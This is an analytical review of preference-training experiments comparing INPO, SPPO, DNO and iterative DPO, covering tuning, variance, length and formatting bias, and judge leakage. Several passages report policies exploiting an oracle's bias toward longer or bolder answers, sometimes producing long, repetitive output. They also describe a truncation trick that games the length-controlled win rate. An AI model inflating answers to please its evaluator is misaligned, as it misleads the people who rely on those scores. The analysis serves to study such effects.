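At the default setting, INPO leads XPO on AlpacaEval by 5.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge (standard error about 0.5, three runs per method). On Arena-Hard, it leads by 5.5 points with a standard error of 1.8. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, at least on AlpacaEval. A shortage of data or compute doesn't explain it either, since XPO used twice as many responses and optimiser steps as INPO, and 12.5 GPU-hours per round to INPO's 7.2.

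Tuning is a better candidate. Nan and colleagues tried four values of β for INPO and describe no search for XPO. The search did not raise INPO's score, because the default was already its best value. But that default was close to 0.005, which Zhang and colleagues had already picked from five values, so INPO started from a well-chosen setting.

A poor choice of β could lower XPO's score by more than five points. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), the LC win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 19.2% at β = 0.01 to 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8. The 10.5-point drop between the first two values is also relevant to the original INPO paper, whose iterative DPO baseline apparently used β = 0.1. The size of the effect will vary with the model and the data, but this one setting can matter as much as the choice of method.

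Using the initial policy's responses may also have hurt XPO's performance. As training improves the current policy, more comparisons are between a good new response and a worse old one, which provides little information about which new response is best. But Tang and colleagues found that responses from the initial policy made offline pairs more useful, so including such responses could have either helped or hurt XPO. A run of plain iterative DPO, with both responses from the current policy, would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one.

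### Step size and the number of rounds

INPO's scores vary far more across step sizes than they differ from XPO's. Reducing β to a quarter of the default put INPO slightly below XPO on AlpacaEval. At one eighth of the default, INPO fell below the untrained model on all four measures in every run.

INPO's target gap between winner and loser, 1/(2β), suggests why. The gap is 67 at the default β and 533 at one eighth of that value. Spread over two responses of 300 tokens each, it rises from 0.11 to 0.89 per token, and a shift of 0.89 multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.4. Changes of that size throughout a response could easily damage the policy's fluency.

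For the three smaller values of β, Nan and colleagues set τ to two thirds of β rather than one third. This doubled the weight anchoring INPO to the initial policy, but INPO still collapsed.

More rounds could also hurt. To match DENPO's computing cost, Nan and colleagues continued INPO's best variant from one of the three sets of runs to a sixth round:

| Policy, single run | GPU-hours | LC, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
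|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, round 3 | 37.7 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 6.97 |
| INPO, best results up to round 6 | up to 45.9 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 7.08 |
| INPO, round 6 | 45.9 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 6.66 |
| DENPO, round 3 | 47.9 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 7.08 |

By the sixth round, INPO had lost its lead over XPO and scored below the untrained model on Arena-Hard. A developer with a good validation test would have stopped earlier and kept the better policy. Nobody ran XPO for a sixth round, so iterative DPO might deteriorate in the same way. Still, the result fits poorly with the theory, in which INPO gets closer to the equilibrium with more rounds.

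DENPO adds a term to an INPO-like loss that rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses probable, which amounts to a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. It also adds a second, adversarial policy that writes one response in each pair and is meant to find responses about which the data contain little information. With these additions, the largest step size went from worst to best.

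The first addition is not specific to games, so developers could also use it with DPO. Nan and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear which one prevented the collapse. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DENPO leads the best INPO setting by 2.1 points (standard error 0.9). Three runs per method are too few to rule out chance for a gap of that size, although the leads under GPT-4o mini are clearer. At the default β, DENPO scored 1.5 points below INPO.

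### Did anyone re-run SPPO's baselines?

The iterative DPO and iterative IPO baselines in the SPPO paper had one training run each. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) appear to provide a second run of both in *S-SPPO*. They state that they implemented the baselines themselves, using SPPO's pipeline and changing only the loss.

However, all 18 AlpacaEval figures for these baselines (two win rates and an average length for each of six policies) are identical to those in the 2024 SPPO paper, as are the MT-Bench scores for iterative DPO. New training runs could not plausibly reproduce all of them. When Chen and colleagues re-evaluated SPPO's released Mistral model without retraining it, even its average answer length changed, from 2,163 to 2,294 characters. The DPO and IPO rows are almost certainly copies, so they add no evidence to the original comparison.

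| Mistral policy after round 3 | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 | identical to 2024 |
| Iterative IPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 | identical to 2024 |
| SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 | copied, as the paper states |
| SPPO, second judge configuration | 34.9 | 39.5 | 2,294 | new evaluation of the released model |
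| S-SPPO | 30.8 | 35.1 | 2,326 | new training |
| S-SPPO, second judge configuration | 36.1 | 40.3 | 2,326 | new training |

Both judge configurations use versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Chen and colleagues did not test iterative DPO or IPO with the second configuration, so SPPO's higher score there does not mean a larger lead over them.

The new training runs concern S-SPPO, a modification of SPPO. Chen and colleagues found that PairRM, SPPO's oracle, often expresses a strong preference between two responses that mean nearly the same thing. S-SPPO measures the similarity S of the winner and the loser with a small text-embedding model and shrinks the win rate towards one half:

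$$\hat w_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\left(\hat w - \tfrac12\right)$$

For example, a response with a win rate of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 gets a corrected win rate of 0.545. With β = 0.001, as in these experiments, the target increase in its log-probability falls from 450 to 45. A second term pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart.

Under the usual judge, S-SPPO's LC win rate is 2.3 points higher than SPPO's with Mistral and 2.2 points higher with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The SPPO scores come from the 2024 paper or its released models, so these gaps also include the effect of any difference between the two training pipelines. Both methods are Nash-style, so the gaps are not direct evidence about iterative DPO.

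Chen and colleagues' evaluations of SPPO's released Llama models are more informative. From the first round to the third, the models' LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 35.7% to 44.8% with the second judge configuration, while their Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 and their MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.93. Chen and colleagues call the Arena-Hard result a "severe performance collapse", which is hard to justify for a drop of 1.2 points. But SPPO's last two rounds added nine points on AlpacaEval without any gain on the other two benchmarks. This matters because most of SPPO's lead over its iterative DPO baseline also appeared in those rounds. SPPO's Mistral models, however, improved on Arena-Hard as well, from 18.7 to 23.3.

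### A re-implementation of DNO-Prct

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at Synopsys rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024 but did not publish them until November 2026. They know of no earlier independent re-implementation.

The re-run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and followed the original three-round recipe on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4-Turbo for both the gold responses and the scores. It kept the two-point margin between winner and loser, except when the policy had beaten the gold response, where one point was enough. Each round also reused up to 30% of the pairs from the round before, and β was 0.1.

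Tsai and colleagues used AlpacaEval's prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and compared each policy with two opponents, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613. Their scores are therefore on a different scale from the usual AlpacaEval scores. All figures in this table are LC win rates.

| Policy | Llama against GPT-4o | Llama against GPT-4-0613 | Mistral against GPT-4o | Mistral against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
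| No training | 31.7 | 49.6 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 66.4 | 7.1 | 23.3 |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 39.0 | 61.4 | 9.9 | 33.6 |
| DNO-Prct, round 2 | 41.6 | 64.9 | 13.6 | 38.7 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 45.3 | 70.2 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| SPPO | 31.3 | 45.9 | – | – |
| Online DPO | 29.9 | 42.2 | – | – |

The recipe works on models other than the one in the original paper, at least as scored by a judge that also labelled the training data. DNO-Prct's lead over offline DPO is larger than the original 3.1 points, but its size depends on the opponent. For Llama, it is 8.3 points against GPT-4o and 3.8 against GPT-4-0613. Answers also grew longer in every round of the main Llama run. The baseline is offline, as in the original experiment, so these leads don't show whether DNO-Prct beats iterative DPO.

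In the last two rows of the table, SPPO scored 1.4 points higher than online DPO, but both policies scored below the model they started from. Tsai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about either method, since two failed runs give little evidence of which does better when it works. Poor settings are the most likely explanation for the failures, because SPPO gained about 16 points on a similar Llama model in its own paper and online DPO has worked well elsewhere. The only tuning was a choice between two learning rates, and Tsai and colleagues found that this choice alone could move a win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

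### What the gold responses contributed

A separate set of runs tested parts of the recipe on the Llama model. Without gold responses, the LC win rate against GPT-4o fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, almost exactly the score of offline DPO. Three runs of the full recipe show that it is premature to conclude from this drop that fresh responses add nothing to offline DPO without a stronger model's answers.

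| Run | Gold responses | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO-Prct, main run | yes | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| DNO-Prct, reference run for the ablation | yes | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| DNO-Prct, run from the test of rating margins | yes | 37.7 | 42.9 |
| DNO-Prct without gold responses | no | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| Offline DPO | not from GPT-4o | 37.0 | 37.6 |

The third run used the same two-point margin as the others but different scripts for pairing and training, with at most 2,000 training steps per round. Although it had gold responses, it scored 6.2 points below the reference run. Implementation details can therefore matter nearly as much as the gold responses, and matching scores from different configurations may be a coincidence.

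The run without gold responses and the offline run also differ in almost everything else. The run without gold responses trained on its own responses, rated by GPT-4o, in three rounds of one epoch each, while the offline run trained for three epochs on responses from a mix of older models, rated by GPT-4. Tsai and colleagues name two controls that would help: offline DPO with the ablation's training budget, and offline DPO on the pairs from DNO-Prct's first round. The second control would show whether fresh responses in later rounds add anything to a single round of well-labelled data.

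Even the drop from 43.9% to 37.0%, which comes from a single configuration, depends on how it is measured. The raw win rate fell by only 0.9 points, and against GPT-4-0613 it rose by 1.9. The reference run's answers were twice as long on average, so nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from the length adjustment.

Without gold responses, DNO-Prct is iterative DPO with a moving reference, and it still scored 5.3 points above the untrained model. If the drop from removing them is real, a method with gold responses could beat iterative DPO without them by about seven points even though both use the same loss. This caution applies to DNO, but gold responses cannot explain the leads of SPPO and INPO, because those policies trained only on their own responses.

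Two other changes had effects of similar size. When Tsai and colleagues always treated the gold response as the winner, the LC win rate fell to 35.2%, probably because this rule penalises the policy even when its answer is better. A policy that started from a fine-tuned checkpoint scored 35.0% without the reused pairs from earlier rounds and 44.9% in a matching run with them. *RLHF Workflow*, by contrast, reported no loss from training only on new pairs. With one run per setting, these results cannot show whether the recipes really differ in this respect.

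### How much do identical runs differ?

The repeated runs let us estimate how much a score varies by chance. Nan and colleagues trained nine configurations three times each, and the pooled standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points of LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.5 points in raw win rate for two other preference methods on a 7B Mistral model, over three runs each. Tsai and colleagues did not repeat any run exactly, but four runs that differed mainly in the number of responses per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

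If each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.0, so two runs of the same method would differ by more than four points about one time in twenty. The next table compares the main leads in LC win rate with this variation.

| Lead | Points | Multiple of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| INPO over iterative DPO, from the SFT model | 14.1 | 7.1 |
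| INPO over iterative DPO, from the Instruct model | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| SPPO over the same team's iterative DPO, best rounds | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| SPPO over Snorkel's iterative DPO | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| DNO over offline DPO, original paper | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| DNO-Prct over offline DPO, Llama re-implementation | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| S-SPPO over SPPO, Mistral | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| INPO over INPO without the KL term | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Chance cannot explain INPO's two leads over iterative DPO, but it could explain SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model and DNO's original lead over offline DPO. SPPO's 4.3-point lead is borderline. These judgments are approximate because other models and recipes may vary more or less than those of Nan and colleagues. Arena-Hard scores vary more. The difference between two single runs on that benchmark has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, excluding the INPO setting that collapsed, so INPO's 5.4-point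 lead starting from the Instruct model is less secure than its 8.2-point lead starting from the SFT model.

Repeating a run does not correct for unequal tuning, because every repetition uses the same settings. In these experiments, settings also affected the results much more than chance did. INPO's average LC win rate varied by 19 points across four step sizes, and DPO's varied by 12.6 points across the values of β in *LSC-DPO*.

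*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared SPPO with DPO over five runs each. It needed no judge because it measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy was 52.6% with SPPO, 49.8% with DPO (standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.3 points) and 52.4% with IPO. SPPO's 2.8-point lead over DPO has a p-value of 0.052, well above the threshold of 0.0026 used to correct for multiple comparisons. SPPO's training loss also diverged, so its settings may not have suited the task. With this much variation, the lead would have had to be about twice as large to pass the threshold, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out a small advantage for SPPO.

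## How much of the advantage comes from longer answers?

Length explains little of SPPO's lead over the iterative DPO baseline from the same team, but it may explain more than half of DNO's original lead over offline DPO. INPO has the largest lead, but its paper reports neither response lengths nor raw win rates, so the published figures don't show how much of that lead comes from length. Repeating a training run doesn't show whether an advantage comes from length, because the judge will favour the longer answers every time.

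### Why preference training lengthens answers

Human labels favour longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two human preference datasets. In conversations with an assistant, winning responses averaged 79.6 tokens and losing ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after standard DPO on these pairs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β produced longer answers.

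To find out why, Park and colleagues looked at the score that DPO implicitly assigns to a response, which is β times its log-ratio. This score had little or no relation to length on the responses in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained policy generated. The training data contain almost no overlong answers, so no labels mark them as bad, and a slight bias toward length can grow unchecked.

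Models also easily learn to write longer answers. On the conversation data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. A run with a length penalty improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

A Nash-style objective does not correct for an oracle's bias toward longer answers. With such a bias, longer answers have higher win rates against the current policy, and DNO, SPPO and INPO all make responses with high win rates more probable. If the oracle always picked the longer answer, the equilibrium policy would write the longest answers it could.

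### How repeated rounds compound the effect

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so their lengths don't change during training. In iterative training, the longer answers from one round become the candidates for the next, and the oracle can again choose the longest.

In the Mistral run of the DNO re-implementation, the policy's answers grew longer with each round. Tsai and colleagues report that its training candidates averaged 806 characters in the first round, 2,049 in the second and 2,951 in the third. Each round used different prompts, but GPT-4o's gold responses to the same prompts averaged 1,148 to 1,446 characters, so the policy was not simply copying their length. On the AlpacaEval prompts, its answers grew from 1,375 characters before training to 2,424, 5,365 and finally 7,506. The Llama policy's answers grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, with most of the increase in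 the first round.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in iterative DPO. They started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7B model based on Mistral, and used a 34B reward model to label preferences. Answers averaged 1,376 characters before training and 2,058 after one round. After three rounds of plain iterative DPO, they averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's, and included meaningless repetition.

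### Iterative DPO with a length penalty

Both teams add a length term to the DPO loss. The derivation subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens, and then follows the same steps as for ordinary DPO. With s as the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, the result is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta s + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

When the winner is longer, the loss adds a length term to the margin to account for part of the preference, so the pair changes the policy less. With α = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues used from the second round on, a winner that is 100 tokens longer adds 2 to the margin and lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times the weight when the winner is longer.

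| Training | Average length (characters) | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | – | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | about 5,600 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 2,045 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

(The paper's text puts the LC win rate of plain iterative DPO at 12%, but 12 points is the gap between its raw and LC win rates.)

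The plain version's raw win rate is 7.3 points higher than the penalised version's, but its length-controlled win rate is 5.0 points lower. The penalised version also scores higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, even though neither score adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, however, offline DPO beats both iterative versions, so the 21-point gain in length-controlled win rate from offline DPO to the penalised version did not carry over to harder prompts. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 72.0% before training to 65.8%.

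The penalised policy's 50.5% is well above INPO's 42.6%, but the two experiments differ too much for a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues used a much larger oracle and took their first-round pairs from an existing dataset of high-quality responses ranked by GPT-4. It is more useful to compare policies within each experiment. Adding a length penalty to iterative DPO raised the LC win rate by 5.0 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment and by 6.8 in *RLHF Workflow*. Both gains are larger than SPPO's 4.3-point lead over the best iterative DPO policy from the same team.

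### How the LC win rate is computed

To remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval scores, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a policy m, the baseline b (GPT-4 Turbo) and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the policy wins is

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

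The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the policy's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second, Δ is the policy's answer length minus the baseline's, and sd(Δ) is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The coefficient φ measures how strongly this policy's wins depend on length. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction.

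The software estimates the difficulties once, from all models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other coefficients separately for each policy, so a new entry never changes old scores. To get the LC win rate, it sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

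Suppose a policy has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and ignore the instruction term.

| Policy's answer | Length term | Predicted win rate | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation longer | +0.61 | 55% | 60% |
| equally long | 0 | 40% | 30% |
| one standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | 27% | 10% |

The raw win rate is the weighted average, 48%. The LC win rate is 40%, the prediction for answers of equal length.

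The adjustment works well in ordinary cases. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed changed its raw win rate by 41 points, but its LC win rate only ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for that improvement is 0.07.

Even with length control, asking for more detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate by 5.0 points and GPT-4-0613's by 3.6. A difference in verbosity between two policies could therefore produce a length-controlled lead as large as SPPO's.

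### What the adjustment misses

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the difference in length between the policy's answers and the baseline's varies enough. If nearly all of the policy's answers are between two and four standard deviations longer, the tanh values range only from 0.96 to 1.00, and the regression cannot separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of better ones.

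In such cases the software tends to attribute the difference to the policy, because it applies a weak penalty to φ. Dubois and colleagues added this penalty to limit a way of gaming the metric. They demonstrated it by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The short answers lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted good results at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

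A policy that sometimes rambles could benefit from the same error in reverse. If its longest answers are failures, the regression estimates that length hurts this policy and predicts a higher win rate at equal length. A few very long answers also inflate the standard deviation. For example, if 5% of a policy's answers are 15,000 characters longer than the baseline's and the rest are 800 longer, the standard deviation is about 3,100. An 800-character surplus then gives a tanh value of 0.25, compared with 0.76 if the standard deviation were 800.

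In the DNO re-implementation, about 5% of the final Llama policy's answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so the average length was 3,786 characters but the median was only 2,796. The Mistral policy's answers were more than five times as long as before training, yet its length-controlled (LC) win rate against GPT-4o was 18.4%, almost the same as its raw win rate of 18.5%. In another Llama run, with answers averaging 5,324 characters, the LC win rate was 2.1 points above the raw one.

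Average length poorly predicts the size or even the direction of the adjustment. The untrained Llama model and the offline DPO policy wrote answers of similar average length, 2,237 and 2,173 characters. Yet the adjustment lowered the Llama model's score against GPT-4-0613 by more than 12 points and raised the DPO policy's by more than 12. Tsai and colleagues caution that they did not validate the regression for unusually long responses, and that Dubois and colleagues tested it with a different judge and different opponents.

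LC win rates are estimated on the assumption that length should not count, so they can also understate real improvement on prompts where a better answer needs to be longer. For example, a complete travel plan or worked proof is often longer than an incomplete one. If training teaches a policy to include the missing steps, the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length bias.

### Does the lead shrink after length control?

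The SPPO paper gives the most complete record of answer lengths. All policies in the table started from the same Mistral model, whose answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| SPPO, win rates from two samples | 1,948 | 1,999 | 1,961 |
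| Snorkel's iterative DPO | – | – | 2,736 |

Wu and colleagues say that answer length grows more moderately under SPPO than under DPO, but their figure for DPO comes from Snorkel's model. By the third round, their own iterative DPO policy gave answers only 26 characters longer than SPPO's. The two are close to matched in length at that point, so longer answers cannot explain SPPO's 7.6-point lead in raw win rate.

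The version of SPPO that estimates win rates from two samples supports this conclusion. Its final answers were 202 characters shorter than the main version's, and its raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but its LC win rate was only 0.3 points lower. It still beat the best iterative DPO policy by 3.8 points in raw win rate and 4.0 in LC win rate, with slightly shorter answers.

The next table compares raw and LC leads. For the DNO-Prct re-implementation, it names the opponent whose answers the judge compared with each policy's.

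| Comparison | Lengths (characters) | Raw lead | LC lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO over the team's iterative DPO, round 3 | 2,163 and 2,189 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| SPPO over the team's iterative DPO, best rounds | 2,163 and 2,028 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| SPPO over Snorkel's iterative DPO | 2,163 and 2,736 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| DNO-Prct over offline DPO, Llama against GPT-4o | 3,786 and 2,173 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| DNO-Prct over offline DPO, Llama against GPT-4-0613 | 3,786 and 2,173 | 20.5 | 3.8 |
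| DNO-Prct over offline DPO, Mistral against GPT-4o | 7,506 and 1,465 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| DNO-Prct over offline DPO, Mistral against GPT-4-0613 | 7,506 and 1,465 | 13.2 | 14.9 |

After controlling for length, SPPO's lead over its own team's baseline shrinks slightly, even in the third round, when the average lengths were almost equal. Lengths may still differ on individual prompts, and the regression fits a separate φ for each policy. SPPO's lead over Snorkel, which gives longer answers, grows but could still be due to chance.

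In the original DNO experiment, length control cut the lead over offline DPO by more than half. Tsai and colleagues report that answers at least doubled in length during training, so length plausibly explains much of the raw lead. Their own results are harder to interpret. With length control, the Llama lead against GPT-4-0613 nearly disappears, mainly because the adjustment raises the offline DPO score substantially. The Mistral leads barely change or grow, although the trained answers were five times as long as the baseline's. It is more likely that the adjustment failed there than that length made no difference.

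INPO's main AlpacaEval scores are LC win rates, which should remove much of the ordinary length effect. But without published answer lengths, nobody can check whether INPO's answers fell within the range the LC regression normally handles, and its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores have no length adjustment. INPO's answers may well be long, because the method is closely related to iterative IPO, which produced the longest answers in the SPPO experiments. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited the oracle's preference for length. INPO used a different oracle, so its answers may have grown less than IPO's, or more.

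The 61% win rate of online IPO over online DPO on summarisation is also a raw figure. Calandriello and colleagues do not report the lengths of the summaries, so a difference in length could account for some of the result.

### What a matched-length comparison would add

A more direct test would compare the raw win rates of INPO and iterative DPO at the same answer length. A developer could add the length penalty to both methods, train each with several values of α, and plot win rate against average length. If INPO won more often at every length, its advantage would not depend on verbosity. If the two curves coincided, INPO's lead would come from answer length, and iterative DPO could match it with a different α.

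Park and colleagues compared versions of DPO at similar answer lengths. Runs with a small β and a length penalty produced answers about as long as those from runs with a large β and no penalty, but the small-β runs had win rates higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. Policies with the same average length can therefore differ widely in win rate because of β alone, so a matched-length test of INPO would also require tuning β for both methods.

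Regrouping the existing verdicts takes less work but is less reliable. A *length-balanced* win rate is the average of the policy's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. This average is unreliable when a policy's answers are almost always longer, because the second group then contains very few prompts. It is also easier to game. The truncation trick raised GPT-4's length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for its LC win rate.

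### Lists, bold text and emojis

Answers of equal length can still differ in formatting, which affects the judge's choice. Putting ten phrases in bold adds only 40 asterisks, or 2% of a 2,000-character answer, so a regression on length will hardly adjust for it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a formatting feature, removed the feature, and asked several evaluators to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased evaluator would pick the formatted version about half the time.

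| Evaluator | Role in the INPO experiments | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3-8B pairwise preference model | apparently the main oracle | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX reward model | alternative oracle | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

People also tend to prefer bold text and lists, but less strongly than GPT-4 does, and they don't share its preference for emojis. Some formatting helps readers, so removing the whole effect of formatting would also remove some real quality, as with length.

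Iterative training amplifies preferences for bold text and lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained reward models with a few extra pairs in which the bold or list version always won. List pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised one model's preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. They then ran iterative DPO with biased reward models, starting from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model as INPO. One round on 20,000 prompts made bold text and lists about as common as offline DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds made them more common still.

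These experiments did not include a Nash-style loss, but INPO and its iterative DPO baseline trained with the same oracle, so the oracle's preference for formatting applied equally to both. Under their respective settings, INPO kept widening the gap between winning and losing answers after the baseline had nearly stopped, so it may have learned more of the oracle's preferences in three rounds. The effect could be large enough to matter, since removing markdown lowered one Llama model's Arena-Hard score by 7.0 points, and INPO's leads on that benchmark are 8.2 and 5.4 points.

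Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can include features besides length. An evaluator could add the numbers of bold phrases and list items, then predict the win rate if both answers had the same formatting. The saved answers and verdicts for INPO and its baseline would be enough to do this without new training or judgments.

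## Does the advantage survive a change of judge?

On AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO beat a DPO baseline under three different judges, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Iterative IPO ranked first when its own training oracle judged the policies, but last when GPT-4 Turbo did. DNO's published leads all come from a judge that had also labelled DNO's training data.

A judge and an oracle can share preferences about length and formatting. They can also share preferences that are harder to count and include in a regression, such as those about tone or the way an answer opens. Changing the judge tests for all of these shared preferences at once.

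### How closely are the oracle and the judge related?

If the oracle and the judge are the same model, the policy learns the preferences that the benchmark rewards. If they are related, for example because one was trained on the other's output, the policy learns some of those preferences. An independent judge shares with the oracle only the preferences that any good evaluator would have and the biases that language models have in common.

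| Experiment | Oracle | Judge | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | GPT-4-Turbo, which also wrote the gold responses | GPT-4 Turbo | same model |
| DNO-Prct re-implementation | GPT-4o, which also wrote the gold responses | GPT-4o | same model |
| SPPO | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | separate models |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | separate models |
| Online IPO on summaries | 3B preference model | PaLM 2 | separate models |

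Separate models are not always independent. GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so a reward model fitted to them would inherit some of GPT-4's preferences.

### How much does a judge favour models trained on its data?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, the "student", on each set of answers. Each of the three large models judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

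Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score compares each student's result under its own teacher with its average under both judges:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge awards its own student 60% of the comparisons and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. These are the averages over both benchmarks for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

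| How the judge influenced the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to iterative DPO and to most Nash-style methods, where the oracle chooses between responses that the policy wrote. Its score on AlpacaEval alone was 2.7% after a single stage of DPO, so several rounds with the same oracle might produce more leakage.

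DNO falls between labelling and imitation because it trains on the judge's responses as well as its labels. In the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o's response was the winner in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the round and the model. Applying the AlpacaEval leakage scores for labelling (2.7%) and imitation (18.4%) to DNO's original LC win rate of 22.6% gives a crude estimate of 0.6 to 3.5 points of inflation. The upper end exceeds DNO's 3.1-point lead over offline DPO. However, GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the baseline's data, so some of the inflation would cancel.

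For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero: −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. The score measures how differently two judges rate the same students, so it is also zero if both judges share a bias. Replacing GPT-4o with a Llama judge may therefore be a weaker test than replacing it with Gemini, even though all three come from different companies.

Leakage differs from *self-preference*, a judge's bias towards its own answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students do have recognisable styles. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

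On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares every policy's answers with its own. Self-preference should lower the scores of two competing policies by similar amounts, unless one of them has learned to write more like GPT-4 Turbo, for example by training on gold responses from GPT-4 Turbo.

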